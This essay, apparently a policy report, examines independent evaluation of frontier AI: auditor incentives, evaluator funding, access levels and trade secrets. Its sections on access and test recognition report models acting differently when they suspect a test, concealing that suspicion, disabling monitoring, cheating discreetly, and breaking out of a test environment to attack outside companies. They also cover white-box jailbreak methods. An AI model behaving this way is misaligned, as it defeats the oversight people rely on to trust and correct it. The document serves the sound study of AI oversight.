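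Near the end of the trial, the researchers also ran backchecks at a sample of plants under the old rules to compare how often auditors misreported in each group. Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. This share was 23 percentage points lower under the new rules, a fall of about 80%.

The readings for particulates, the fine dust that comes out of a chimney, show what the false reports looked like:

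| Share of particulate readings just under the limit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 73% | 39% |
| According to the backchecks | 19% | 14% |

"Just under" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Auditors under the old rules seem to have favoured numbers that were legal but not suspiciously low. Under the new rules they still did this, but far less.

Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules at the same time. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants the researchers had assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. So the false reports didn't come from a few crooked firms that better vetting could have weeded out. This is probably the most important result for AI, where people often defend an evaluator by vouching for the integrity of its staff.

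About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, from 57%, which could easily be chance.

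Pollution fell without much change in compliance because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases when it found a plant at more than ten times the limit, compared with under 10% when a plant was less than 50% above the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed a plant's behaviour only where the plant expected someone to act on them.

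### What a package of reforms cannot show

Each plant under the new rules got all of the changes, and the sample was too small to test them separately, so we can't tell from the trial which ones made the difference. Auditors under the new rules were already reporting higher pollution in the first year, before accuracy affected their pay. When the bonus began, their readings rose by a further 0.26 standard deviations. But the researchers introduced the bonus for everyone at the same time, so something else that changed then may explain the rise.

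Duflo and colleagues expect most of the parts to be weak on their own. Backchecks do little if a plant can still reward leniency by rehiring the auditor, and without backchecks an auditor can take a higher fee without doing better work. More government scrutiny doesn't seem to have been a substitute either. In a parallel experiment, extra inspections raised the number of visits a plant received each year from 1.4 to 3.1, but pollution did not fall by a statistically significant amount, according to the preliminary analysis that Duflo and colleagues gave their funder.

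The trial also lasted only two years. The researchers acknowledge that the people doing the backchecks might have started to collude with the auditors if it had run longer.

### From 473 plants to a handful of developers

Gujarat had hundreds of plants and, in the trial's first year, 42 audit firms. Only three or four companies may be at the frontier of AI at any time, so an evaluator will meet the same clients repeatedly, even if assignments are random. An evaluator that earned all its fees equally from four developers would get 25% of its revenue from each, well above the usual limits of 10% or 15%. Brundage and colleagues recognise this and suggest that AI may need a higher threshold.

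A lottery would stop a developer from picking the most lenient evaluator, which is its main purpose. But in such a small market, the evaluator would know that it was likely to be assigned to the same developer again before long, and would need to stay on good terms with the people there.

Random assignment also works best when examiners are interchangeable. Any certified firm in Gujarat could measure sulphur dioxide, but SecureBio's biologists can't replace Apollo's specialists in scheming. A lottery would have to run separately within each field, and some fields might have only two or three evaluators. Evaluators also need time to learn how a developer trains and monitors its models. Duflo and colleagues make the same point about financial audits, and suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when they first have to learn the client's books.

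The backcheck and pay for accuracy are the hardest parts to copy in AI. A second team can take another sample of the same wastewater and get a number that everyone accepts. A second AI evaluator could rerun a test and discover that the first had invented its results or set the test up wrongly, but if the test itself was poor, both would get the same wrong answer. Pay for accuracy would be harder still, since nobody knows the true chance that a model will cause a catastrophe. Paying evaluators to agree with one another would penalise anyone who noticed something the others had missed.

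The law also required Gujarat's plants to submit audits, with penalties that included closure, yet about 30% submitted none in a given year. A voluntary scheme that developers could leave at any time would presumably do worse.

One advantage of a small market is that reputation matters more. The researchers think examiners in concentrated markets have better reasons to do good work, even when their clients hire them. They add that even very concentrated markets in the United States have not kept reporting reliably honest without oversight; Andersen, for example, had only four rivals of its size.

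### Who funds AI evaluators

METR has gone further than many evaluators in refusing developers' money. It takes no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. It relies on philanthropy, though a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC. It has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so it can pay them for some time without developers' money.

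METR does accept help in kind. It discloses that it uses "significant free tokens" (tokens are the units of text by which developers charge for their models) for its evaluations, research and engineering. With $71 million, it could presumably buy tokens if a developer stopped supplying them, but it could not buy access to an unreleased model that the developer didn't want to share.

By contrast, Anthropic said it would directly fund its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, because the work was important and urgent. It conceded that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and said that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources". So Anthropic both chose and pays this evaluator. Faculty's parent company, Accenture, has a further interest, since it and Anthropic announced a partnership in December 2025 to bring Anthropic's models to large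 businesses. The signatories of the evaluators' letter wanted to rule out this kind of outside contract.

Goodfire, one of the four organisations OpenAI engaged in November, is a commercial company that analyses the internal workings of models. Zvi relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire's leaders care about things other than money. But shareholders in a company that a developer might buy stand to gain from that developer's good opinion, even if no sale happens.

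Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Zvi thought this looked a lot like contract work. Such work may well make OpenAI's models safer, and there is nothing wrong with a company hiring experts, but the public shouldn't count it as an independent check.

A developer that pays for a test may also get to see the questions. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, created FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing models. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, up from around 2% for earlier models. Epoch didn't disclose until around then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and their contract had prevented Epoch from revealing this sooner. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about the arrangement.

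Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu later admitted that the organisation should have pushed harder for transparency. He said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was holding some back as a check. Nobody has shown that OpenAI cheated, but many readers of the score had assumed that the company had never seen the questions. A developer could come to own the questions of a safety test in the same way as it did with this mathematics test.

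### Friends, donors and beliefs

An evaluator that refuses developers' money may still be close to their staff. Sceptics can object that nonprofit evaluators share friends and some donors with the safety teams they examine, and that the same arguments persuaded both groups that advanced AI might be catastrophic.

METR's hiring and funding both give some reason for concern about its independence. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, writes that it competes directly with frontier developers for staff. People who could have taken a job at a developer can usually still take one later. METR also lists recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its sources of support. That fund's main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led the first large investment round in Anthropic, a company that METR evaluates, in 2021. Tallinn has also spent years warning about the dangers of AI, so it would be silly to assume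 that he wants lenient reports.

These ties could lead an evaluator to overstate risk or to understate it. An evaluator who believes that AI could kill everyone has a reason to report danger, and perhaps to exaggerate it. One whose friends work on a developer's safety team may be too ready to believe that the team has the problem under control.

The larger effect may be on what evaluators choose to test. An evaluator can be honest about every test it runs and still leave out a danger that nobody in its circle worries about. Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, observed that outside evaluators working with frontier developers appeared to focus exclusively on extreme risks. They thought this neglected other serious harms, such as those from the way AI interacts with economic and political forces.

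Some psychologists argue that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in their clients' interests. The Gujarat trial counts against the strongest version of this claim, because the same firms became much more truthful when their incentives changed. But those firms only had to record instrument readings. An evaluator deciding whether a developer's safety argument is convincing has far more room to be swayed by sympathy.

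It would be better to add evaluators from other circles, including academics, security firms and people who doubt the catastrophic scenarios altogether, than to bar everyone with friends at a developer. The evaluators' letter asks for differing viewpoints, but a developer that picks its own evaluators also decides which viewpoints it hears.

### Remedies

Each of the main remedies deals with only some of the four questions.

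| Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled industry fund | A developer no longer picks or pays its own evaluator | Developers may withdraw, or influence the fund together |
| Compulsory levy | Developers can't withhold the money | Who chooses the evaluators |
| Payment by insurers | The payer loses money if the evaluation is too lenient | Harm beyond what the policy covers |
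| Payment by government | Evaluators don't need developers' fees | Political pressure and budget cuts |
| Random assignment | Developers can't shop for leniency | Repeated dealings with the same few companies |
| Cooling-off periods | Evaluators can't move straight into a developer's job, or the reverse | Friendships and longer-term hopes |
| Disclosure | Readers can allow for the conflict | The conflict itself |

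Koivula and Tlaie have made one of the more detailed proposals for a pooled fund. Each leading company would contribute perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at $10 million to $50 million per company. They say this is similar to what large American companies pay their financial auditors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. At $50 million each, two companies would contribute more than METR's $71 million, so the cost is hardly an obstacle.

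The main weakness of such a fund is that developers share some interests. No developer wants evaluators to alarm the public about the whole industry, and a fund that depends on voluntary contributions may be reluctant to hire an evaluator that does. Gruetzemacher and colleagues' consortium, which would have included both developers and evaluators, would have the same problem. A levy set by law is better in this respect, because a developer that disliked a report could not stop paying. Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy could pay for a substantial expansion of evaluation in some cases.

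Insurers are attractive payers because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. But their losses stop at the policy limit, just as the firm's losses in the earlier worked example stopped at its own value, so insurers would also spend too little on guarding against a catastrophe.

Cooling-off periods require people to wait before moving between a developer and an evaluator, so that the hope of a later job is less likely to influence their work. Brundage and colleagues want them to apply in both directions. Since a strict rule would shut out scarce experts, they suggest that a developer's recent employees could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical question while someone else leads the evaluation. The lead evaluator should not directly own shares in the developer, and everyone else involved should disclose any they hold. Former employees can't always sell their shares quickly,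 because many developers are still private companies. A subcontractor with a conflict of interest could also control the evaluation in the lead's name, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues give for making leads sign their findings. Signatures have improved results in financial auditing.

Koivula and Tlaie also want evaluators to rotate after a set period. After Enron, three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission argued unsuccessfully for mandatory rotation of company auditors. I don't expect rotation alone to help much. Gujarat had a three-year limit under its old rules, and auditors there still misreported 29% of readings. If the company picks the replacement, the next auditor has the same reason to be lenient.

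Disclosure is the easiest remedy and the only one evaluators can adopt without permission, unless they have signed a contract that forbids it. It helps most when it comes before people rely on the result, as the FrontierMath case shows. It doesn't help readers who can't tell how much a disclosed conflict changed the report.

Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one way of paying evaluators, because there is so little evidence on the alternatives, but they wanted to see progress by the end of 2026. Developers could make some progress without waiting for a law. They could pay into a fund, let its administrators pick the evaluators, and sign fixed-term agreements that they cannot end early over an unwelcome finding. The developer would then neither choose nor directly pay the evaluator, and the evaluator would be protected until the agreement expired. The developer would still decide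 whether anyone got access to its next model.

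## Deep access and what it reveals

Even an independent evaluator can report only on what the developer lets it see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) started much of the current debate about how much access evaluators should have. As far as the public knew at the time, outside evaluators of the leading proprietary models had worked mainly with black-box access.

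Their main argument is that querying a model can reveal a failure but can't rule one out, because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. The evaluator has to guess which inputs matter, so the result depends partly on how good the guesses are. A developer that knows the questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw. If a filter sits in front of the model, an evaluator who sees only the final output can't study the model and the filter separately.

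*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) presents black-box access as the necessary minimum and finds that it has several advantages. The same test can run on very different systems because the evaluator doesn't need to know how they work inside. Querying also gives evidence about the actual system and carries less risk than opening up the internals. These points are compatible with Casper and colleagues, but they leave open when an evaluator needs more access, which depends on the claim it is trying to check.

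### Eight kinds of access

| Access | A safety claim the evaluator can now check |
|---|---|
| Black-box queries | The public version refuses a given set of dangerous requests |
| Versions without safeguards, with reasoning visible | The model would be little help to a bioterrorist who got past its safeguards |
| Fine-tuning | A little extra training will not bring back a dangerous ability |
| White-box access | The model's good behaviour does not depend on its recognising the test |
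| Training data | The developer removed dangerous biology from the material the model learned from |
| Checkpoints and training records | Training stopped the model from cheating, and did not just teach it to cheat discreetly |
| Internal-use logs | The model has rarely or never disobeyed staff in real work |
| Documents and interviews | The developer followed its own procedure before release |

Black-box queries to the public version of a model show how it responds to an ordinary user. If the model refuses 500 differently worded requests for help with a nerve agent, that is some evidence that it refuses such requests in general, but no evidence about how much it has learned about nerve agents.

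To find that out, the evaluator needs the version SecureBio asks for, without filters or safety fine-tuning, and preferably the chain of thought as well. A low score on a biology test then suggests that the model lacks the knowledge, since no safeguards are holding back its answers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) still classes all of this as black-box access, because the evaluator sees only what the model writes. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match how they reached them, so what the model writes can mislead the evaluator.

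Fine-tuning means training the model further on examples that the evaluator chooses. Safety training often suppresses an ability without removing it, and researchers have almost entirely undone the safeguards of some language models by fine-tuning them on a small number of harmful examples. If a few examples restore a dangerous ability, the model already had it, and someone who stole the model could restore it too. If the ability doesn't return, the evaluator may have picked poor examples. Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning as grey-box access, an intermediate level that also lets evaluators see the probability the model gives to each possible next piece of text. Evaluators can use these probabilities to estimate how likely a particular answer is without generating thousands of answers.

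White-box access lets an evaluator see a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. The evaluator can then calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a harmful answer, instead of trying prompts one by one. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so a human tester would be very unlikely to think of them. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way, using an open-source model whose internals they could see, and then found that the attacks also worked on those closed models.

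Casper and colleagues also describe how white-box access could help show that a model doesn't tell conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. An evaluator with black-box access can only compare the model's answers and look for pandering. With white-box access, the evaluator can train a probe, a small program that predicts the user's politics from the model's activations. If no probe can do this, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics and so can't pander to them. A successful probe doesn't by itself show that the model panders, because a model can represent someone's politics without acting on them.

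There is some direct evidence that auditors with deeper access find more. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an auditing game, in which researchers train a model to have a hidden objective and ask other teams to discover it. A team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while a team that could only send queries failed. Because the successful team had both the weights and the data, the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

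### The company's records and staff

The remaining kinds of access, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access, concern how the developer made and used the model. A developer can grant them without revealing the model's weights, and for some claims they provide the only evidence.

Inspecting training data can settle questions that testing the model leaves open. Researchers who inspected widely used public datasets found child-abuse material that others had overlooked. An evaluator with access to a developer's training data could estimate how much dangerous biology content its filters had missed. In the FrontierMath case, an evaluator with this access could have checked whether OpenAI kept its verbal promise not to train on the problems.

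Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) asks for access to the later stages of training. Evaluators would study intermediate checkpoints, the tasks the model practised on, the rewards it received, records of its attempts, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Suppose an early checkpoint openly cheated on programming tasks, the developer penalised the cheating, and the final model appears not to cheat. The penalty may have removed the habit, or it may have taught the model to cheat only where nobody would notice. Either way, the final test results could be the same, so Apollo argues that testing the finished model will not be enough to assess scheming. Apollo intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in demand for them, but the argument doesn't depend on who does them.

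Documents and interviews show what people at a company knew and did. Anyone who had read Boeing's records of the 2012 simulator session could have asked why the safety analysis assumed a four-second response. AI evaluators have sometimes had to accept much less evidence. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI once gave METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. With the internal reports, METR could have judged that for itself.

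### Finding a rare behaviour

Internal-use logs are most valuable for behaviour too rare to show up in a test. Suppose that a model does something harmful, such as deleting files it was told to keep, in 1 of every 100,000 tasks. An evaluator runs 10,000 test tasks. The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%.

More than 90% of the time, the test will find no cases, but that doesn't show that the behaviour never happens. Finding no cases in *n* independent tasks rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above roughly 3/*n*, because at that rate the chance of seeing none is about 5%. With 10,000 tasks, the upper bound is 3 in 10,000, thirty times the true rate. The evaluator would need about 300,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour even once.

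If a developer's staff and agents have already given the model ten million tasks, the developer's logs would contain about 100 cases. These cases would have arisen in actual use, so nobody would have had to imagine the situations in which they occurred.

The evaluator still has to recognise the real cases. Reading 10,000 records at random gives the same 9.5% chance as before, so the evaluator needs software to pick out suspicious records. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software catches 90 of the 100 real cases and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless records. The evaluator then has to check about 100,000 false alarms, which would take one person about four years at five minutes each. It would do better to rank the records and read only the most suspicious, though it would miss some cases.

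Evaluators can also learn little about misuse by the public from logs of internal use, because employees rarely ask a model to help them build a weapon. If a model can switch off monitoring, as OpenAI reported of its own agents in October 2026, the logs may omit the worst incidents.

The calculation somewhat understates what testing can find, because good evaluators don't choose tasks at random. They choose situations that give the model a motive and an opportunity to misbehave, where the rate of misbehaviour may be hundreds of times higher. But a model is also most likely to recognise contrived situations like these as tests.

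### Models that recognise a test

It is no longer safe to assume that black-box results reflect a system's behaviour in practice. In 2024, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* could still describe them as "guaranteed to be faithful" to that behaviour. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access*, written with Brundage's institute and published in May 2026, gives evaluation awareness as the main reason for wanting to see inside a model. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use and adjust its behaviour accordingly.

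A clean test is evidence of safety only if an unsafe model would have been less likely to pass than a safe one. A model that misbehaves in 1% of real tasks would misbehave about ten times in 1,000 tests if it behaved the same way in both, and the evaluator would almost certainly notice. If it recognises 95% of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, the expected number of cases falls to 0.5, and there is a 61% chance that the evaluator sees none. More tests would lower that chance, but if the model recognises every test and behaves perfectly in all of them, no number of tests will reveal the misbehaviour.

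Several recent models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark, have speculated in their reasoning that they were being tested. That alone doesn't show that the suspicion changed what they did. Apollo and OpenAI tested for such an effect in OpenAI's o3 by editing its reasoning and letting it continue. When they removed passages about being tested, the rate at which o3 took covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

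The suspicion therefore affected o3's behaviour, but only moderately. The model misbehaved often enough in both conditions for the tests to detect it, but a more capable model might recognise tests more reliably and restrain itself more consistently.

A model might also suspect that it is being tested without writing so, and then reading its chain of thought would not help. When Anthropic examined the activations of its Mythos Preview model, it found signs of unwritten test recognition at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written recognition. With another method, which describes activations in plain language, Anthropic found signs of recognition 16% of the time where the model had written nothing of the kind. Both methods are imperfect, and the true rate could be higher or lower. But someone who could read only the written reasoning would have missed most of what Anthropic found.

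White-box access lets evaluators counteract a model's awareness of being tested as well as detect it. In a technique called steering, researchers suppress the internal pattern associated with being tested, so that the model treats the test as a real situation, and see whether it behaves worse. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and found some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour. Such results need careful interpretation, since a developer could object that a model with altered internals is no longer the model it sells, and that suppressing one pattern may disturb others. But without steering, an evaluator cannot tell how much of a good result depends on the model's suspicion.

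Apollo asks for access to unedited reasoning, fine-tuning, model versions with fewer safeguards, and activations. It also asks for parity, meaning access equivalent to what the developer used in its own evaluations, unless the developer can show that outside evaluators don't need it. Parity is probably the hardest of these requests to refuse, because a developer that relied on steering to reach its own conclusions can't credibly argue that steering is useless or that the tools for it don't exist.

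The evidence for white-box access comes from a fairly small group of researchers and developers. Developers ran the experiments Apollo cites, either on their own models or jointly with Apollo. Several of Casper's 2024 co-authors worked at Apollo, and Casper co-authored both Charnock's and Brundage's papers. Agreement among these researchers should therefore count for less than if they had reached it independently.

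### How much access is enough

Charnock and colleagues set out what evaluators would need to test a model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. They describe three levels, each combining access to the model, information about it and time for testing. The lowest level gives evaluators black-box access to several versions of the model, including one without safeguards, along with the visible reasoning and basic information about training and safeguards. The middle level adds fine-tuning, output probabilities and a detailed account of the developer's own test methods. The highest adds activations, full internal reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data.

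Even the lowest access level gives evaluators at least 20 business days. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, which was too short to qualify for that level. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues thought developers could clearly already offer the middle level. They also wrote that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model.

They argue that one kind of access generally can't replace another. A backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, may be very hard to find by querying, even for someone who has the full training data. Goyal and colleagues directly tested whether one kind of access can replace another and found more mixed results. They simulated evaluations with small neural networks, varying each network's size, how many queries it could make and how much of a model's internals it could see.

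How much deeper access helped depended on the task. For estimating whether a simple classifier treated two groups differently, more queries and a larger network helped more than deeper access. For detecting whether a developer had swapped a model's real response for its response to a different input, access was decisive. For spotting lies told by four large language models, seeing the first hidden layer (one stage of the model's internal computation) was crucial, but seeing further layers added little. When the researchers tried kinds of lies that the network hadn't trained on, a larger network still helped, but more access did not always help.

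Developers could fairly cite this study against a blanket demand for full white-box access. If an evaluator wants to measure discrimination, being allowed many queries may help it more than having the weights. But the networks learned from examples that the researchers had already labelled as lies or honest answers. An evaluator looking for scheming in a new model has no such labels and may not know what scheming looks like. Goyal and colleagues also point out that better methods might achieve more with the same access, so their results may understate what each level of access makes possible.

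### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues ask how much confidence readers should place in an evaluator's conclusion. Their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) grade an examination by what the evaluator verified and what it had to take on trust.

| Level | Access | What the evaluator takes on trust | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions, with reasoning visible and filters off; some internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company says about itself | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks |
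| AAL-2, moderate | Partial access to internals; samples of logs and training data; safety documents; interviews across departments | The samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | The company's own tests hold up when repeated, and it followed its release procedure |
| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision; continuous monitoring | The monitoring works, and at least one evaluator is honest and competent | There are no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size |
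| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Nobody has found a completely new way to cheat or a flaw in well-studied cryptography | The company is keeping to agreed restrictions, even if it is trying to evade them |

The levels measure confidence in a finding, whatever the finding is. In an AAL-3 examination, evaluators could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible.

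An AAL-1 examination typically takes a few weeks and might cost $300,000 to $600,000. It can expose a dangerous ability that standard tests bring out, or a safeguard that plainly doesn't work, but it reveals little about the rest of the company. An AAL-2 examination takes months and might cost $1 million or more. The evaluator relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It can catch a developer that reports only favourable results, and it checks that the model it tested is the one the public gets. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

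The higher levels cover the whole company because an evaluator can assess a model correctly and still misjudge the danger. The flagship product may be well controlled while an internal tool with wider permissions is not. A developer may loosen a filter or connect a new tool the week after the test. Its public service may be secure while the model's weights are stored on a poorly protected server. A thief could then steal the weights and run the model without any safeguards.

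In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. They estimate that examinations at either level would cost several million dollars a year, so money for the examinations themselves is not the main obstacle.

The hardest problem arises at AAL-3, where an evaluator must check what the company shows it, as at AAL-2, and also be confident that nothing important is missing. An employee can switch off a safety feature in moments, or carry a model out of the building on a USB stick. Evaluators could look for hidden models by accounting for all the company's computing power, so that no large training run could go unnoticed, but doing this reliably is technically difficult. Whistleblowers could reveal some of what evaluators miss, and Brundage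 and colleagues suggest paying them bounties.

The records that would satisfy a sceptic are often the ones a company most needs to protect. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, partly solve this by letting a company prove a statement about its data without revealing the data, but they require too much computing to be practical at this scale. Developers and evaluators have tried systems that keep the model secret from the evaluator and the test secret from the developer, but only with small models that were not for sale.

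A conclusion about a company that changes its systems every day may be out of date within a week, so both upper assurance levels also require continuous monitoring. Embedded evaluators are one fairly simple way to provide some of this monitoring, and American regulators already use similar arrangements at nuclear power plants and the largest banks. But an embedded evaluator with an employee's access could still fall well short of AAL-3 without the authority to investigate a problem wherever it led.

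Even AAL-3 would not satisfy someone who believed the company would exploit any opportunity to deceive. AAL-4 is for such cases, for example if the United States and China agreed on safety standards and each wanted proof that the other's companies were complying.

### Time, tools and people

Access helps little if evaluators don't have time to use it. In an early account of its methods, UK AISI said that light automated tests took a few days but gave low confidence that they had revealed a model's full capabilities. The deepest tests, which involved experts probing the model by hand and sometimes studies of human users, took several weeks. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Giving these evaluators thousands of pages of internal documents as well would not help much, because they couldn't read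 that much before the model's release.

Computing power limits them too. If each of the 300,000 tasks in the earlier example cost a dollar to run, the total would equal the lower cost estimate for an entire AAL-1 examination. Tasks in which an agent works for hours would cost far more.

The tools for reading a model's internals are still immature. Casper and colleagues acknowledged this in 2024, and progress since then has been uneven. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which white-box lie detectors only slightly outperformed black-box ones, and other work in which existing detectors systematically missed certain kinds of lies. Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, warned the US Senate that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were degrading, in testimony that Apollo posted on 30 September 2026.

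Full access doesn't guarantee success either. Redwood Research criticised the assessment of Mythos Preview partly because the auditing games cited in support of it had failed to catch a deliberately flawed model of similar ability. It also warned that if training had produced a misaligned model, the assessment of that model would probably be less reliable too. Redwood thought that other developers' assessments often had the same problems, but worse. If a developer can miss a flaw in a model it built, an outside team using the same methods may miss it as well. Deeper access lets outsiders check the developer's work and try other methods, but the method needed to find a flaw may not exist yet.

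A developer could also hide something by handing over more material than a small team can review. A frontier developer probably produces more logs, messages and test results in a day than METR's staff could read in a year. Evaluators can reduce this risk by starting with a specific claim, such as that no model has disabled its monitoring in the past six months, and requesting the records that would show it to be false. They also need to be free to look beyond these claims, since a developer that chooses all of them can leave out the ones it doesn't want checked.

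Each additional record also creates a security risk, and developers have trade secrets to protect. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, worked with 39 experts on a matrix that maps types of access to their risks.

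## Trade secrets and control over published findings

AI developers have valuable trade secrets to protect. But a company can also cite trade secrecy to suppress an embarrassing finding, and outsiders will struggle to tell the two cases apart.

### What developers fear

The most valuable secret is usually a model's weights, because someone who stole them could run the model without paying to train it. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) puts the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars. An evaluator without access to the weights can still learn secrets from the model's outputs. Researchers have used the probabilities that a closed model gives to possible next words to work out part of its architecture, the internal structure that developers now tend not to disclose.

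Other secrets are simple enough for an evaluator to remember. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better architectures and training methods halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. If an evaluator learns a technique that cuts the cost of a $1 billion training run by a fifth, a passing remark to a friend at a rival firm could be worth $200 million, and searching the evaluator's laptop would not reveal the leak. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who review several companies could pass on such knowledge unintentionally.

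Developers' concern about sharing trade secrets with evaluators is reasonable, even though evaluators may not add much to the risk of leaks that developers already run with their own staff. If 500 employees know a secret and 24 evaluators learn it too, about 5% more people can leak it. But many evaluators routinely work for rival developers at the same time, which employees rarely do.

An evaluator who studies a model's safety filters learns how to get past them, and a report that explained this in detail would help attackers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as one reason the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, along with the commercial sensitivity of its computing and training. It presents outside evaluation as the solution, because evaluators can see the confidential evidence and publish their conclusions.

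Outside tests can also harm people who have nothing to do with them. To test hacking ability, evaluators often give a model without safeguards targets to attack inside a sealed environment. In 2026, tests involving the security contractor Irregular went wrong. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) write that a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet, and that Anthropic's models then broke into three outside companies, stealing data in one case and planting malware in another. Nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic found the breaches months later, when it reviewed its records after OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

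Anthropic then paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models. According to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*, it has since restarted them with new requirements for outside organisations that run high-risk tests. After an accident like this, a developer can reasonably ask how an evaluator will isolate its test environment. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own testing, so bringing all evaluations in-house would not remove the danger.

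### Safeguards and what they cost the evaluator

Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage the security risks with methods that other industries already use, such as accounts that expire automatically, records of who opened which file, and escorts for visitors. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely show confidential material to financial auditors and potential buyers. The comparison is imperfect because Coca-Cola's auditors can check its accounts without knowing the recipe, while an AI evaluator may need to see a developer's trade secrets. For example, the way a developer trained its model to reason may be its most valuable trade secret and also the best evidence on whether training taught the model to cheat.

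A company can take the fairly simple precaution of keeping the work on its premises. When METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring system in July and August 2026, each sent one researcher. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that OpenAI had both researchers accompanied on site and gave them devices that never left the premises. On-site work also helps evaluators, who can use the company's own tools and question the engineers who built them. But evaluators on borrowed laptops may have to do without their usual software, and they must assume that the company can see everything they type.

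Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only a restricted subteam of a few evaluators see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The rest of the team has to accept the subteam's account without seeing the documents, so they may not catch a misreading.

Evaluators can also work by remote execution. They write code, and the developer runs it on its own servers and returns only the results, so the weights never leave the company. In one proposed system, the developer must first read and approve all of the evaluator's code. This slows down exploratory work, where evaluators choose each experiment based on the last result. If approval takes two working days, an evaluator with 20 working days gets at most ten rounds. The developer also learns what the evaluator is testing.

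A newer idea is to have an AI model read material that is too sensitive to share and summarise it for the evaluator. If the developer's own model writes the summaries, the evaluator is relying on the system it is examining. Models also make unintentional mistakes. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, who used AI agents to analyse records from the Hugging Face attack, as saying their output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". An evaluator should therefore ask to compare a random sample of summaries with the originals. If 100 comparisons reveal no serious omission, the evaluator can be fairly confident that fewer than about 3% of the summaries have one.

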